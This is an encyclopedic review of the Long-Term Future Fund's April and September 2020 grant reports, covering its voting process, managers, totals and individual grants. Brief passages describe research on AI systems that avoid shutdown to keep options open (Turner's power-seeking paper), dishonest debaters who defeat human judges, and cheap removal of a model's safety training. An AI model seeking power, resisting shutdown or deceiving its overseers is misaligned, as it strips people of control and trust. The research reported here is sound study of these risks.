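# The Long-Term Future Fund's April and September 2020 Grant Reports

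## The Fund, its managers and the two reports

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF, or the Fund) was a pooled donation fund that made grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, chiefly by reducing the risk of global catastrophes. It was part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Its managers based their work on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In 2020 the Fund published two payout reports, which list the grants made in a round and give a manager's reasons for each. The reports cover 24 grants totaling $947,100. Most of the grants paid for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, research on the long-term future, or training people to do either.

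Donors gave to the Fund through EA Funds, a platform that also hosted funds for animal welfare, global health and building the EA movement. They picked a fund and left the choice of grants to its managers. EA Funds began in 2017 and for most of 2020 was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement. The two separated later that year but kept a common parent organisation. The Fund has since closed. Its managers stepped back, according to *Closing the LTFF*, and EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. *Effective Altruism Funds*, a donor guide from Giving What We Can, dates the launch to August 2026.

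The managers thought the Fund was most useful for small grants. In the second report, EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), they argued that individual donors cannot easily pay a lone researcher, and that large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy, then the largest longtermist funder, were less active at that scale. In December, when the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, wrote that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. He added that many donors disliked giving to people or young groups without charity status, because they often could not deduct such gifts from tax. CEA had set up a way to make those gifts deductible.

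In the same session a manager put the Fund's balance at about $315,000 and its usual spending at about $1.5 million a year, or $500,000 a round. The manager's other figures imply that donors had given about $1.2 million by then in 2020. The managers generally funded whatever cleared a certain bar, without explicitly taking the balance into account, rather than dividing a fixed budget among the best applicants.

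### From application to payment

The fullest accounts of how the Fund reached decisions date from shortly after the two rounds. In its November 2020 report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) announced a document describing the process, and the December question session added detail. Nothing in the April or September reports conflicts with these accounts.

The Fund's managers chose grants from applications submitted in open rounds, so the mix of grants depended heavily on who applied. Asya Bergal, who became a manager in mid-2020, recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that there were three rounds a year with something like 50 applications in each. In 2020 the Fund received 211 applications and funded 34, or about one in six. The acceptance rate was probably higher in the two rounds these reports cover, because the November round drew three times as many applications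 as the one before it. If the March and July rounds were about equal in size, each had roughly 42 applications, and the managers funded 20 of roughly 84.

Managers then rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. The Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund, later put this share at about 40%, compared with under 5% for its own applications. The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, who read it closely and often interviewed the applicant or sent questions. For some applications, the manager also read the applicant's earlier work, contacted references or asked outside experts. The manager then wrote a brief summary for the others and attached a vote.

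A manager voted on a grant by scoring it from −5 to +5. Zero meant no impact, and a negative score meant the manager expected the grant to do harm. Other managers could add their own scores, and the average decided whether the grant was approved. The Long-Term Future Fund later said that the passing mark had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5.

Averaging can approve a proposal that a majority vote would reject. Suppose five managers score a proposal 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 2.6, so the proposal passes a mark of 2.5 even though three of the five scored it below that. In December, the Fund's side defended the method because it let an excited minority carry a grant that most of the committee would not have approved. That suits hits-based giving, the practice of funding projects that will probably achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. But averaging can also block a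 grant that most managers support. If four managers give a proposal 4 and the fifth, fearing serious harm, gives it −5, the average is 2.2 and the proposal fails.

The managers discussed grants as well as scoring them. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) described a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion for its April 2019 round, and two notes in the September 2020 report also mention voting and discussion. These notes record recusals, in which a manager withdraws from a decision because of a personal or professional tie. Adam Gleave, a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, took no part in the discussion or vote on CHAI's grant. Bergal did the same for AI Impacts, a research group that employed her as a contractor.

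The managers did not publish their scores or write down formal forecasts of what a grant would produce. Habryka explained in December that getting five rather disagreeable people to agree on a measurable question took too long to be practical for many grants. At LessWrong, the discussion site where Habryka worked, one useful set of forecasts had usually taken five to ten hours. Anyone checking the managers' predictions therefore has to work from the probabilities and expectations they happened to include in the reports.

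Formally, the managers only recommended grants. CEA did due diligence on each one before paying it and required grantees to report how they had spent the money. When logistical problems made it hard for CEA to pay, the managers sometimes passed the application to a private donor, with the applicant's permission.

The written rationale came last, and by the November report the managers were showing each one to the grantee before publication. Every rationale in the April and September reports appears under one person's name, which can mislead readers because several people scored each grant and their reasons could differ. In the CHAI write-up, for instance, Habryka expressed doubts about the centre's style of research and added that most of the other managers probably did not share them.

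### The managers

All the managers were volunteers. Matt Wage chaired the committee; Bergal later described the chair as a slightly special manager who assigned the applications. Helen Toner wrote the rationales for two April grants, one on competition law and one to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical and computer-science research on keeping advanced AI in line with human intentions. Habryka wrote eight of the 24 rationales, more than anyone else.

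In the first report, EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020), Habryka wrote that the write-ups were less detailed than earlier ones, partly because of the pandemic. Habryka had also become less excited about what the Fund could add at the margin, and so had decided to spend less time on it. Habryka estimated about a 40% chance of producing longer write-ups for that round or the next.

Matt Fallshaw left the committee in 2019, citing time constraints, and Alex Zhu left early in 2020. The Fund looked for new managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, both because Zhu had left and because the existing managers expected more good applications in those fields. Wage appointed the new managers after consulting the existing managers and advisers, and each newcomer served one trial round first.

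Gleave's trial was the March round, which led to the April report. He was a doctoral student under the AI researcher Stuart Russell, had interned at the AI company DeepMind and had earlier worked as a quantitative trader. He wrote three of the April rationales, including one for research on how altruists should invest, in which he drew on his trading experience. Bergal's trial was the July round. Besides working at AI Impacts, she wrote summaries for the AI Alignment Newsletter and forecast trends in computer hardware at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both newcomers came from the small field that received much of the Fund's money. Their knowledge of it helped them judge applications, but their jobs in it led to the two recusals.

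Jonas Vollmer advised the Fund during the April round. His reasoning led the managers to make one grant, to Pablo Stafforini for an encyclopedia of effective altruism, so they let him write the case for it. By September he had joined CEA as Head of EA Funds, responsible for the longer-term strategy of the whole platform.

Wage left the 2020 committee, and Bergal took over as chair in February 2021. Soon afterwards, EA Funds (2021) announced a regular team of Bergal, Habryka and Gleave.

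### Publication

EA Funds gave the first report a payout date of 15 April 2020. The report went up on the EA Funds website on 27 April, according to a note that the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) later attached to the EA Forum copy. That copy was the report's first appearance on the Forum. The second report has a payout date of 4 September. Habryka posted both to the Forum on 18 September, the September report at 10:25 UTC and the April report three minutes later, as the Forum's listing for that month shows.

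The April report was on the EA Funds site for almost five months before it had a discussion thread on the Forum. By then the managers had already chosen and paid the September grants, so comments in the thread could not have influenced those decisions. The April report also drew less discussion, with seven comments compared with 27 on the September report.

Both Forum entries link to the EA Funds site. Neither links to LessWrong, although other entries in the same listing do. A separate LessWrong copy may exist, but the known discussions of the two reports took place on the EA Forum.

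### The totals

| April 2020 report | Amount | September 2020 report | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $100,000 | CHAI | $75,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | $100,000 | AI Impacts | $75,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | $68,200 | Robert Miles | $60,000 |
| Anthony Aguirre (Metaculus) | $65,000 | Center for Election Science | $50,000 |
| Dan Hendrycks | $55,000 | Gavin Taylor | $30,000 |
| Tushant Jha | $40,000 | Alex Turner (off-cycle) | $30,000 |
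| Michael Dickens | $33,000 | Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning (off-cycle) | $26,300 |
| Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield | $32,000 | Joe Collman | $25,000 |
| Will Bradshaw | $25,000 | Charlie Rogers-Smith | $7,900 |
| Pablo Stafforini | $17,000 | Alexis Carlier | $5,000 |
| Vincent Luczkow | $10,000 | Claudia Shi (off-cycle) | $5,000 |
| Sofia Jativa Vega | $7,700 | Gopal Sarma (off-cycle) | $5,000 |
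| **Sum of the grants** | **$552,900** | **Sum of the grants** | **$394,200** |

Most of the grants were small, but in each round three organizations received about half the money. In April, MIRI, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the research group Rethink Priorities received $268,200, or 49% of the total. In September, CHAI, AI Impacts and the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for a different voting method in US elections, received $200,000, or 51%. The managers say in the September report that they plan to "continue to focus" on small projects and individuals, which describes their grants better by number of recipients than by dollars.

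The September report's twelve grants total $394,200, which matches the figure EA Funds gave. The eight grants of the regular round come to $327,900. Four off-cycle grants, which the managers had made outside the regular rounds and not yet reported, come to $66,300. Shi's grant dates from November 2019 and the other three from January 2020.

The totals stated in the April report do not match its grants. EA Funds gave a total of $488,350 and 13 grantees at the top of the report, but the 12 grants below add up to $552,900, which is $64,550 more. EA Funds' payout spreadsheet lists the same 12 amounts, so an error in one of the report's entries is unlikely to be the cause.

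Hua and Belfield shared a grant, and counting them as separate recipients would explain the count of 13. Bergal's figure of 34 grants for the year also fits 12 grants in April, not 13, since the November report has 11 grants and the September report has 11 that date from 2020.

The difference in dollars is harder to explain. Every grant on the April list is a multiple of $100, so no selection from it can produce a total ending in $50. Leaving out the $65,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus comes closest to the lower total of any single omission, but still misses by $450. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) gives the Fund's spending for all of 2020 as $1.4 million, but the year's grants round to that figure with either April total. The gap remains unexplained, but $552,900 is the safer number because two itemised lists support it, while the lower total appears only in the report's heading.

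## The April 2020 grants and the dispute over MIRI

Five people wrote the cases for the 12 grants made in April. The grants to 80,000 Hours and MIRI were for general support, so both organizations could decide how to spend the money. The other grants each paid for a particular project or person.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Case written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | $100,000 | General support | Matt Wage |
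| MIRI | $100,000 | General support | Helen Toner |
| Rethink Priorities | $68,200 | Research on nuclear weapons and AI arms control | Matt Wage |
| Anthony Aguirre (Metaculus) | $65,000 | Making the forecasting platform useful to EA and other organisations | Oliver Habryka |
| Dan Hendrycks | $55,000 | A test of how well language models predict human values | Adam Gleave |
| Tushant Jha | $40,000 | Research on long-term strategy and AI alignment, and training for it | Oliver Habryka |
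| Michael Dickens | $33,000 | Research on how altruists should invest and when they should give | Adam Gleave |
| Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield | $32,000 | Research on competition law and long-term AI strategy | Helen Toner |
| Will Bradshaw | $25,000 | Research on handling dangerous information | Oliver Habryka |
| Pablo Stafforini | $17,000 | First articles for an encyclopedia of effective altruism | Jonas Vollmer |
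| Vincent Luczkow | $10,000 | Research on limiting an AI system's side effects | Adam Gleave |
| Sofia Jativa Vega | $7,700 | A project on inferring people's mental models from their behaviour | Oliver Habryka |

### References

Habryka based three grants, worth $72,700 in total, mostly on the opinions of people he trusted. The largest went to Tushant Jha, who wanted to visit several organisations that study existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). Jha had won a place on a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre, but immigration delays had kept them from taking it up. Jha had published little. In the report on the EA Funds site, Habryka wrote that he based the grant mainly on strong references and a few conversations, and predicted that Jha would produce more public work in the coming months.

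Will Bradshaw was working with Anders Sandberg of FHI on information hazards, which are cases where spreading true information could do harm. Habryka thought the topic was important and had received too little public research, and he trusted several people who had reviewed Bradshaw's work and were excited about it. After the managers had recommended the grant, Bradshaw asked whether he could also use it to respond to the coronavirus pandemic, mainly by helping to use the crisis to prompt more long-term work on biological risks. The managers let him choose between the two projects.

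Sofia Jativa Vega, who had a doctorate in neuroscience, planned to work with FHI's Stuart Armstrong on AI systems that infer how people think and use this to predict their preferences. Habryka had many disagreements with Armstrong's research agenda but trusted his methods and judgement, and Armstrong was keen on the project. Habryka thought this was enough to justify a grant as small as $7,700.

A manager can learn things from references that a young researcher's publications don't show, but readers of the report couldn't check them. Habryka didn't quote the references for Jha and Bradshaw or name the people who gave them. All three applicants also had a connection to FHI, so the managers were partly relying on one institute's judgement for all three.

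### Track records

The managers gave $266,200, almost half the round's money, to four recipients mainly because of their past work. Wage was especially optimistic about 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He wrote that it had a strong team and had become the largest single source of recruits to effective altruism. The share of people in the movement who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours rose from 9% to 13% to 25% between 2016 and 2018. These figures are good evidence that the charity brought people in, but they don't show how many of them moved into useful careers, which was the charity's purpose.

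Wage also argued that 80,000 Hours had missed its fundraising target and seemed to be running out of plausible funders. But the EA Infrastructure Fund, the sister fund for building the movement, gave 80,000 Hours $150,000 in its March round and another $300,000 in July. Although the charity may still have had a gap to fill in April, it was less dependent on Wage's committee than his description implies.

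He gave more specific reasons for supporting Rethink Priorities. He liked that the group chose questions it could make progress on and published results often, and outside references he trusted had praised its earlier work. Its research on the long-term future had less funding than most such work, and he doubted that the group could expand it without the grant. He also said that because the group published so much, it would soon be clear whether the research was good, and the movement could stop funding it if it was not.

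Metaculus had asked the Fund for $150,000 in April 2019 and received $70,000. Habryka worried at the time that the platform would struggle without someone working on it full-time, and that it was competing with the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting organisation with far more people and money. By April 2020, as far as Habryka knew, Tamay Besiroglu was working on Metaculus full-time. Habryka had also come to prefer Metaculus to the Good Judgment Project in some respects. Its users could enter a probability distribution instead of a single number, and its team wrote questions that mattered more to people working on catastrophic risks. This is the only April 2020 write-up in which a manager checks an earlier doubt against later events. The two grants came to $135,000, close to the original request.

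Michael Dickens planned to study investment strategies for altruists, and whether they should give now or save to give later. Gleave, the former trader, judged Dickens's earlier essays to be straightforward but useful applications of standard models of asset prices. He disagreed with some of their claims, but noted that Dickens had marked those as controversial.

### Neglected questions and small bets

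Toner supported Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's work on whether competition law might rule out some proposals for making advanced AI safer, because researchers had discussed the problem for some time but almost nobody had studied it seriously. Many such proposals involve cooperation between AI developers, for example by merging several research groups into a consortium, and competition law restricts what rival companies may agree with one another. Hua had seven years' experience as a competition lawyer, and Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

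They completed the work they had proposed, and their paper, *AI & Antitrust*, appeared in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in 2021. The question has become more practical since then. By late 2026 MIRI was writing about calls from the heads of AI companies, and from more than a thousand employees, for a possible industry-wide slowdown. Competitors that agreed to slow down together would need to know whether the law allowed it.

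The fund gave Vincent Luczkow a small grant based mainly on his promise as a researcher. He was a master's student at Mila, a leading AI institute in Montreal, and was about to start a doctorate. His topic was how to build an AI system that pursues its goal while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. The managers had little of his work to judge, but Mila had admitted him and his referees praised his motivation.

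Gleave's argument was mostly about money. Mila paid its students the equivalent of about $18,000 to $21,500 a year, while American universities typically offered at least $40,000, and Gleave had seen students get less done because they were short of money. The $10,000 equalled roughly half a year's stipend, and Luczkow could use it to attend conferences and avoid teaching work. Gleave saw little risk beyond losing the money.

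### Hendrycks's benchmark

Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, planned to build a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) that would measure how well language models predict people's moral judgements. The grant was restricted to this project and would mainly pay online workers to write and check questions and answers.

Gleave thought that benchmarks could draw AI researchers' attention to a problem. He called this a hits-based grant because most benchmarks attract few users and a few become very influential. He was encouraged by several benchmarks that Hendrycks had already made. He supported testing language models in particular because people express their more abstract preferences in language, and because developers usually train a model on a large body of text before adapting it to a task. He thought it made sense to find out first how much such models had already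 learned about human values.

Gleave worried that a model that could predict moral judgements might be no better aligned, since it could know what people think is right and not act on it. He also feared that researchers would overlook this limitation and conclude that value learning, the problem of getting AI systems to learn what people want, was "solved". He expected most of the benefit to come from a better understanding of what language models lacked, and from wider interest in human values among the researchers who built them.

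Hendrycks and colleagues released the benchmark later in 2020 as the ETHICS dataset, with a paper called *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. The dataset covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and everyday morality. The models they tested could predict only some of the judgements, so nobody had grounds at the time to call the problem solved. Gleave's first worry becomes more serious as models improve, because high scores on such a test become easier to get but remain weak evidence of how a model will behave.

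### Stafforini's encyclopedia

Stafforini asked for $17,000 to spend six months writing the first articles for an encyclopedia of effective altruism. He had managed EA Concepts, which Vollmer considered the most successful earlier attempt, and was one of the main editors of Wikipedia's articles on the movement. Vollmer thought an encyclopedia would help newcomers and help members find research scattered across journals, blogs and websites.

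The managers were unsure what would happen after the six months. Several earlier encyclopedias had failed to take off or had fallen out of date, and Stafforini had not addressed in his application who would maintain this one. Vollmer sent him questions and suggested that he approach CEA about replacing EA Concepts. Stafforini's answers reassured Vollmer about the writing, but Vollmer put the chance that the project would be well maintained in the longer term at only 35%. At that probability, the Fund was paying about $49,000 per expected well-maintained encyclopedia, which is still cheap.

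Vollmer's 35% is the only numerical forecast about a grantee in the April report. The EA Forum's wiki grew out of Stafforini's work, so the articles did find a permanent home, but it is less clear whether anyone has maintained them well. In the stored history of the wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry, the text was last changed in July 2022. MIRI had changed its priorities by 2025, so the entry needed updating. Users were still filing new posts under it that year, so it had lasted better as a way to sort posts than as an encyclopedia article, but one entry is not enough to settle the forecast.

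### The case for MIRI

Wage liked Rethink Priorities partly because anyone could read its work, whereas Toner had to make the case for MIRI, which kept much of its work secret. She wrote that MIRI was also hard to evaluate because much of its public research did not fit into an existing discipline, and because the argument that the research mattered depended on guesses about how AI would develop.

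She nevertheless thought there was enough evidence that MIRI was doing good work, citing the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires, and signs that well-established outside reviewers thought very highly of some of its output. MIRI was expanding rapidly, having added eight research staff in two years, and expected a ninth in February 2020 (MIRI, 2019). Toner did not discuss any of the hires individually. Her one concrete example was a paper on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, which *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted.

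*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes cases where each of the two leading decision theories goes wrong, and proposes a third. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best results, while evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under the paper's alternative, functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. This matters when the same procedure is running in more than one place. If two copies of a program play a game against each other, they will make the same choice, so each should choose as if it were choosing for both.

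All seven Forum comments on the April report were about this paper. One commenter, writing under the Long-Term Future Fund's (2020) copy of the report, objected that journal acceptance does not show that a paper is of very high quality. The commenter also considered one paper in a couple of years an extremely low bar for an organisation, since many doctoral students publish more than that on their own.

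One commenter defended the journal, arguing that most doctoral students never publish anywhere as good. The journal ranked fourth among general philosophy journals in one poll and accepted about 5% of submissions. The critic answered that doctoral students in computer science at Berkeley typically do publish at the top conferences in their areas. Those conferences accept perhaps 25% of papers, which would make the journal five times as hard to get into. The critic distrusted acceptance rates as a measure of quality but admitted that the gap was larger than expected. The critic still thought it too little to count significantly in MIRI's favour, given the organisation's size and how long it had existed. Another commenter thought that publishing as a student was more common in computer science than in philosophy, which would make the comparison unfair to MIRI.

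The 5% figure is uncertain. APA Journal Surveys' *Journal of Philosophy* gives a rate of 21.55%, based on 181 first decisions, but that may well be too high. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Detailed submissions data for journals* (2014) called an almost identical figure from author questionnaires a surprising quirk, because the same data gave 3.9% for a comparable journal. Authors with good news may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire. The critic's argument works with either number, because it was mainly about how few papers there were.

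Toner could reply that she wanted some sign that experts outside MIRI's circle respected its work, not a measure of its productivity. One acceptance by a demanding journal does provide such a sign. The more serious problem is that the paper was on a different subject from the secret research that made MIRI hard to judge, so its acceptance was very weak evidence about that research. The acceptance did show that MIRI's executive director could co-write good academic philosophy. But MIRI's *New paper* (2017) had announced a version of the paper three years before the grant, and the credit belonged only partly to MIRI because Levinstein was a university philosopher.

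### What $100,000 could change

The Fund had supported MIRI three times before, with $488,994 in July 2018, $40,000 that November and $50,000 in April 2019. The new grant was twice the size of the last one but small compared with MIRI's other income. On 27 April MIRI (2020) announced the grant together with $7,703,750 over two years from Open Philanthropy, the largest grant MIRI had ever received. Including money still to come from an earlier grant, Open Philanthropy would provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget.

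Open Philanthropy had also found MIRI hard to assess. It gave $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research agenda, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes its difficulty in evaluating the technical quality of the work. In 2020 it still saw the pros and cons in much the same way, and it set the amount of its grant by combining the judgements of a committee. A far larger funder had therefore not solved Toner's problem, but its grant had removed most of the financial need for hers. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), a record from Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money, dates the award to February, two months before the Fund's payout date.

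MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, so the $100,000 grant covered about five days of its spending. The grant's most noticeable effect may have been to make up a third of a shortfall, since MIRI had counted on $600,000 from another funder, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and received $300,000. For nearly the same sum, $99,700, the Fund paid for Jha, Bradshaw, Stafforini, Luczkow and Jativa Vega together. The managers funded whatever met their standard, so they were not choosing between MIRI and these five, but the comparison shows how much further the money went with individuals. Toner's case for MIRI does not mention money, although Wage discussed the finances of both organisations he recommended.

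### MIRI after the grant

Eight months later, in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The researchers had been looking for a new foundation for AI that people could align with human intentions, without relying on today's method of training a system through many small corrections. Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep the project as their main effort. He did not know whether the fault lay in their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff were leaving because of the failure.

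In December 2019, before the grant, MIRI reported steady progress on this research but disappointment with its concrete results. Toner does not discuss that statement in her write-up, although it was direct evidence about the work she could not see.

MIRI had some successes that year. Its researchers published new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is true, as well as a survey of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. One failure also does not prove that a hits-based grant was a bad bet, since funders who make such grants should expect ambitious projects to fail. But Toner had argued that the evidence already showed good work, not that MIRI was a long shot. MIRI's leaders soon reached a gloomier conclusion about the largest part of the research.

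Technical research was MIRI's main focus until about 2022 (MIRI 2025). By 2024, MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research (MIRI 2024). It now tries to warn the public and governments about superintelligent AI and to work out how countries could halt its development, though it still supports a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI 2025). It is best known for the bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

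Donors have supported the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from its first fundraiser in six years, followed by $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also financed Open Philanthropy. The Fund's managers can claim little credit for this, because they backed MIRI as a research institute and their money covered less than a week of its costs.

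## The September 2020 grants and the dispute over Robert Miles

Nine of the 12 grants in the September report, worth $287,900 or 73% of the money, were mainly about AI. The last four in the table are off-cycle grants.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Case written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $75,000 | A research engineer for its technical projects | Oliver Habryka |
| AI Impacts | $75,000 | Research on how advanced AI will develop | Adam Gleave |
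| Robert Miles | $60,000 | Videos on AI safety, and media help for organisations in the field | Oliver Habryka |
| Center for Election Science | $50,000 | General support for its voting-reform campaigns | Matt Wage |
| Gavin Taylor | $30,000 | A computational study of a light-based antiviral | Asya Bergal |
| Joe Collman | $25,000 | Research on AI safety via debate | Adam Gleave |
| Charlie Rogers-Smith | $7,900 | Alignment research and job applications | Matt Wage |
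| Alexis Carlier | $5,000 | A survey of experts on AI risk scenarios | Asya Bergal |
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Research on why AI systems might seek power | Oliver Habryka |
| Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning (CaSPAR) | $26,300 | A summer camp for Cambridge students | Oliver Habryka |
| Claudia Shi | $5,000 | A social event at a machine-learning conference | Helen Toner |
| Gopal Sarma | $5,000 | A workshop on verified software | Matt Wage |

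### Good researchers, doubtful directions

Habryka supported CHAI although he doubted much of its research. He judged the application mainly as a request for general support, and his strongest reason for supporting it was the people CHAI had hosted, especially Rohin Shah, who wrote the AI Alignment Newsletter. But Shah was about to leave, and Habryka thought most of Shah's impact had come from explaining research and building the field, which he didn't see the rest of CHAI doing.

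His deeper objection was to safety research that tried to fit too closely into mainstream machine learning. Several authors had told him that during peer review they had to cut their papers' most important contributions to alignment, and often had to add distracting material, such as simulations whose results anyone could predict.

Even so, CHAI seemed to have helped Shah work well, and Habryka was fairly optimistic that it would find other people as good as Shah. CHAI's students had also reported that earlier engineers had improved their research. Habryka thought there was about a 20% chance he would change his mind about the value of similar grants.

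Turner's case was similar. He was a doctoral student at Oregon State who worked on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for its side effects. When the Fund first supported him in 2019, Habryka thought this approach very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. He probably would not have recommended that grant, or one so large, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work. But he admired Turner for reading many mathematics textbooks, asking for public feedback early, and starting on open problems long before he had covered all the background. By 2020 Habryka was still sceptical but more open to the approach, because Turner had got more out of it than he expected.

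The best-known result of this research is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Turner and four co-authors presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. The paper's argument can be illustrated with an agent that can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among ten others. If the 11 outcomes get their values at random, shutdown has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best, so for most goals the best policy is to stay on and keep the options open. The paper proves a more general version of this. Turner had posted a first draft in December 2019, so the January 2020 grant could have contributed only to its later development.

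The theorem is about optimal policies, whereas training produces systems that are not optimal and whose goals are not drawn at random. Turner later wrote on LessWrong that he fantasised about retracting the paper because it might mislead people into using optimal policies to forecast what trained systems would do. Habryka made a related criticism in *April 2023*, a payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). He regretted that the overly academic presentation of Turner's paper had led people to overestimate the strength of its results. He had similarly complained in 2020, when discussing CHAI, that researchers had made their work respectable to academics but lost some of its meaning in the process.

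Habryka nevertheless called the grants to Turner probably among the best the Fund had made in recent years. He still disagreed with the research directions, but he thought work that had shown he was partly wrong was especially worth funding. Habryka was judging his own recommendations, so his verdict is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. By then the Fund had approved five grants to Turner and his team since January 2020, totalling $426,911. One of them topped up Turner's pay during a research fellowship at CHAI, which fits Habryka's hope that the centre would attract other good people after Shah.

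### Fair shares and independent researchers

Gleave had fewer doubts about AI Impacts. He said much of its research addressed fairly obvious questions that, surprisingly, nobody else had looked into. Academics have little incentive to summarise existing evidence or work across disciplines, and AI Impacts did both. It had recently interviewed researchers who expected AI to turn out well by default, and it was collecting historical examples of sudden technological progress. The group later ran some of the largest surveys of AI researchers, including one in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. This later work supports Gleave's view that it picked useful questions.

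The $75,000 was about a fifth of the group's budget. Gleave said that when the managers supported an established organisation, they often tried to contribute a "fair share", based on the Fund's share of all funding in the area. If the Fund provided a fifth of the money available to such groups, for example, it would offer each group about a fifth of its budget and expect other donors to cover the rest. Without such a rule, each donor may wait for the others to pay, or several may fill the same gap. The rule also encourages organisations to find several sources of income, so that losing one does less damage.

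A fair-share rule divides costs among donors regardless of how much good the next dollar would do. Gleave didn't expect the value of extra money to fall sharply, so a larger grant to AI Impacts might have done as much good per dollar. Stopping at a fifth made sense only if other donors gave their shares. The managers also applied the rule loosely, since their April grant to MIRI covered only about 1.3% of its spending that year.

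Gleave set a fairly high bar for researchers who wanted to work alone, because he believed most people are more productive in an organisation, but Joe Collman met it. Collman had already used a $10,000 grant to study AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. The hope is that a judge who could not find the answer without help can still recognise when one side has exposed a flaw in the other's argument. Gleave had received good feedback on this work, and Collman had begun collaborating with Beth Barnes, who was testing debate on human subjects at OpenAI.

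In December 2020 Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious obstacle to debate. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that neither side can find the mistake in it, even though both know there is one. The finding was useful, though it is hard to say how much Collman contributed to it.

### Grants on other people's judgement

Bergal largely deferred to colleagues in physics and biological risk when she recommended Gavin Taylor's antiviral study. Taylor wanted to calculate which viruses might break apart when pulses of light made them vibrate at their resonant frequency. If the method worked, people might adapt it quickly to new viruses. The experts thought it plausible, although other groups had recently started similar work. Bergal admitted that she had no good way to compare such a narrow project with the Fund's other options, such as spending another $30,000 on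 AI research.

Wage also thought someone else was better placed to judge Charlie Rogers-Smith, who hoped to spend a year on research in Yarin Gal's group at Oxford. Gal could assess the proposal and probably fund it, but that would take time, so the managers gave Rogers-Smith enough money to finish the proposal or find another position. He went on to work in AI safety, and in 2023 he co-wrote a paper for the safety organisation Palisade Research on how cheaply someone could remove the safety training from one of Meta's language models.

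Carlier's survey had the clearest result of the small grants. Bergal thought leading researchers' views strongly influenced what others worked on, yet only a few had written their views down, often imprecisely. She expected Carlier to get many responses because he had already worked with prominent people in the field. Sam Clarke, Carlier and Jonas Schuett published the survey in 2021, with replies from 75 of the 135 researchers they invited. The respondents disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. This supports Bergal's suspicion that the few published views were unrepresentative. The survey was very good value for a $5,000 grant that also covered other projects.

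About 100 people attended Shi's event at NeurIPS in December 2019. After the organisers returned $1,863, it cost about $31 per person. Sarma's workshop was on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. A few safety researchers were optimistic about the technique, and Wage considered the workshop a cheap way to support it. The pandemic delayed the workshop until 2021.

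CaSPAR also postponed its camp to 2021 because of the pandemic. Habryka knew of promising people who credited a similar camp, SPARC, with getting them involved in long-term work, and he had good references for CaSPAR's staff. His main worry was that the organisers planned for only 16 students. He thought about 30 was ideal because students could form many connections while keeping a high level of trust.

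### Approval voting

The Center for Election Science campaigns for approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Suppose 60% of voters prefer either of two similar candidates and 40% prefer a third. If everyone has one vote, the 60% may split evenly between the two, and the third candidate would win. With approval voting, they can support both. Wage wrote that experts widely considered approval voting a significant improvement, and that it might lead to better decisions in government. The group had won a ballot measure in Fargo, North Dakota, and was campaigning in St. Louis. It hoped to win over larger cities next, and eventually whole states.

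St. Louis voters adopted approval voting that November, two months after the report. The Fund gave the group another $50,000 in 2021, and Gleave made the case for the grant in *December 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021). He put the cost of the two victories at about $10 per voter, so each of the Fund's grants would pay for reform among roughly 5,000 voters. He was confident that the group could win in more cities but less sure that this mattered much for the long-term future, since most local governments have little influence on it. Approval voting also makes no difference in a race between two candidates, and American presidential elections are usually such races. He thought the most plausible benefit was that countries or new international institutions would copy successful cities.

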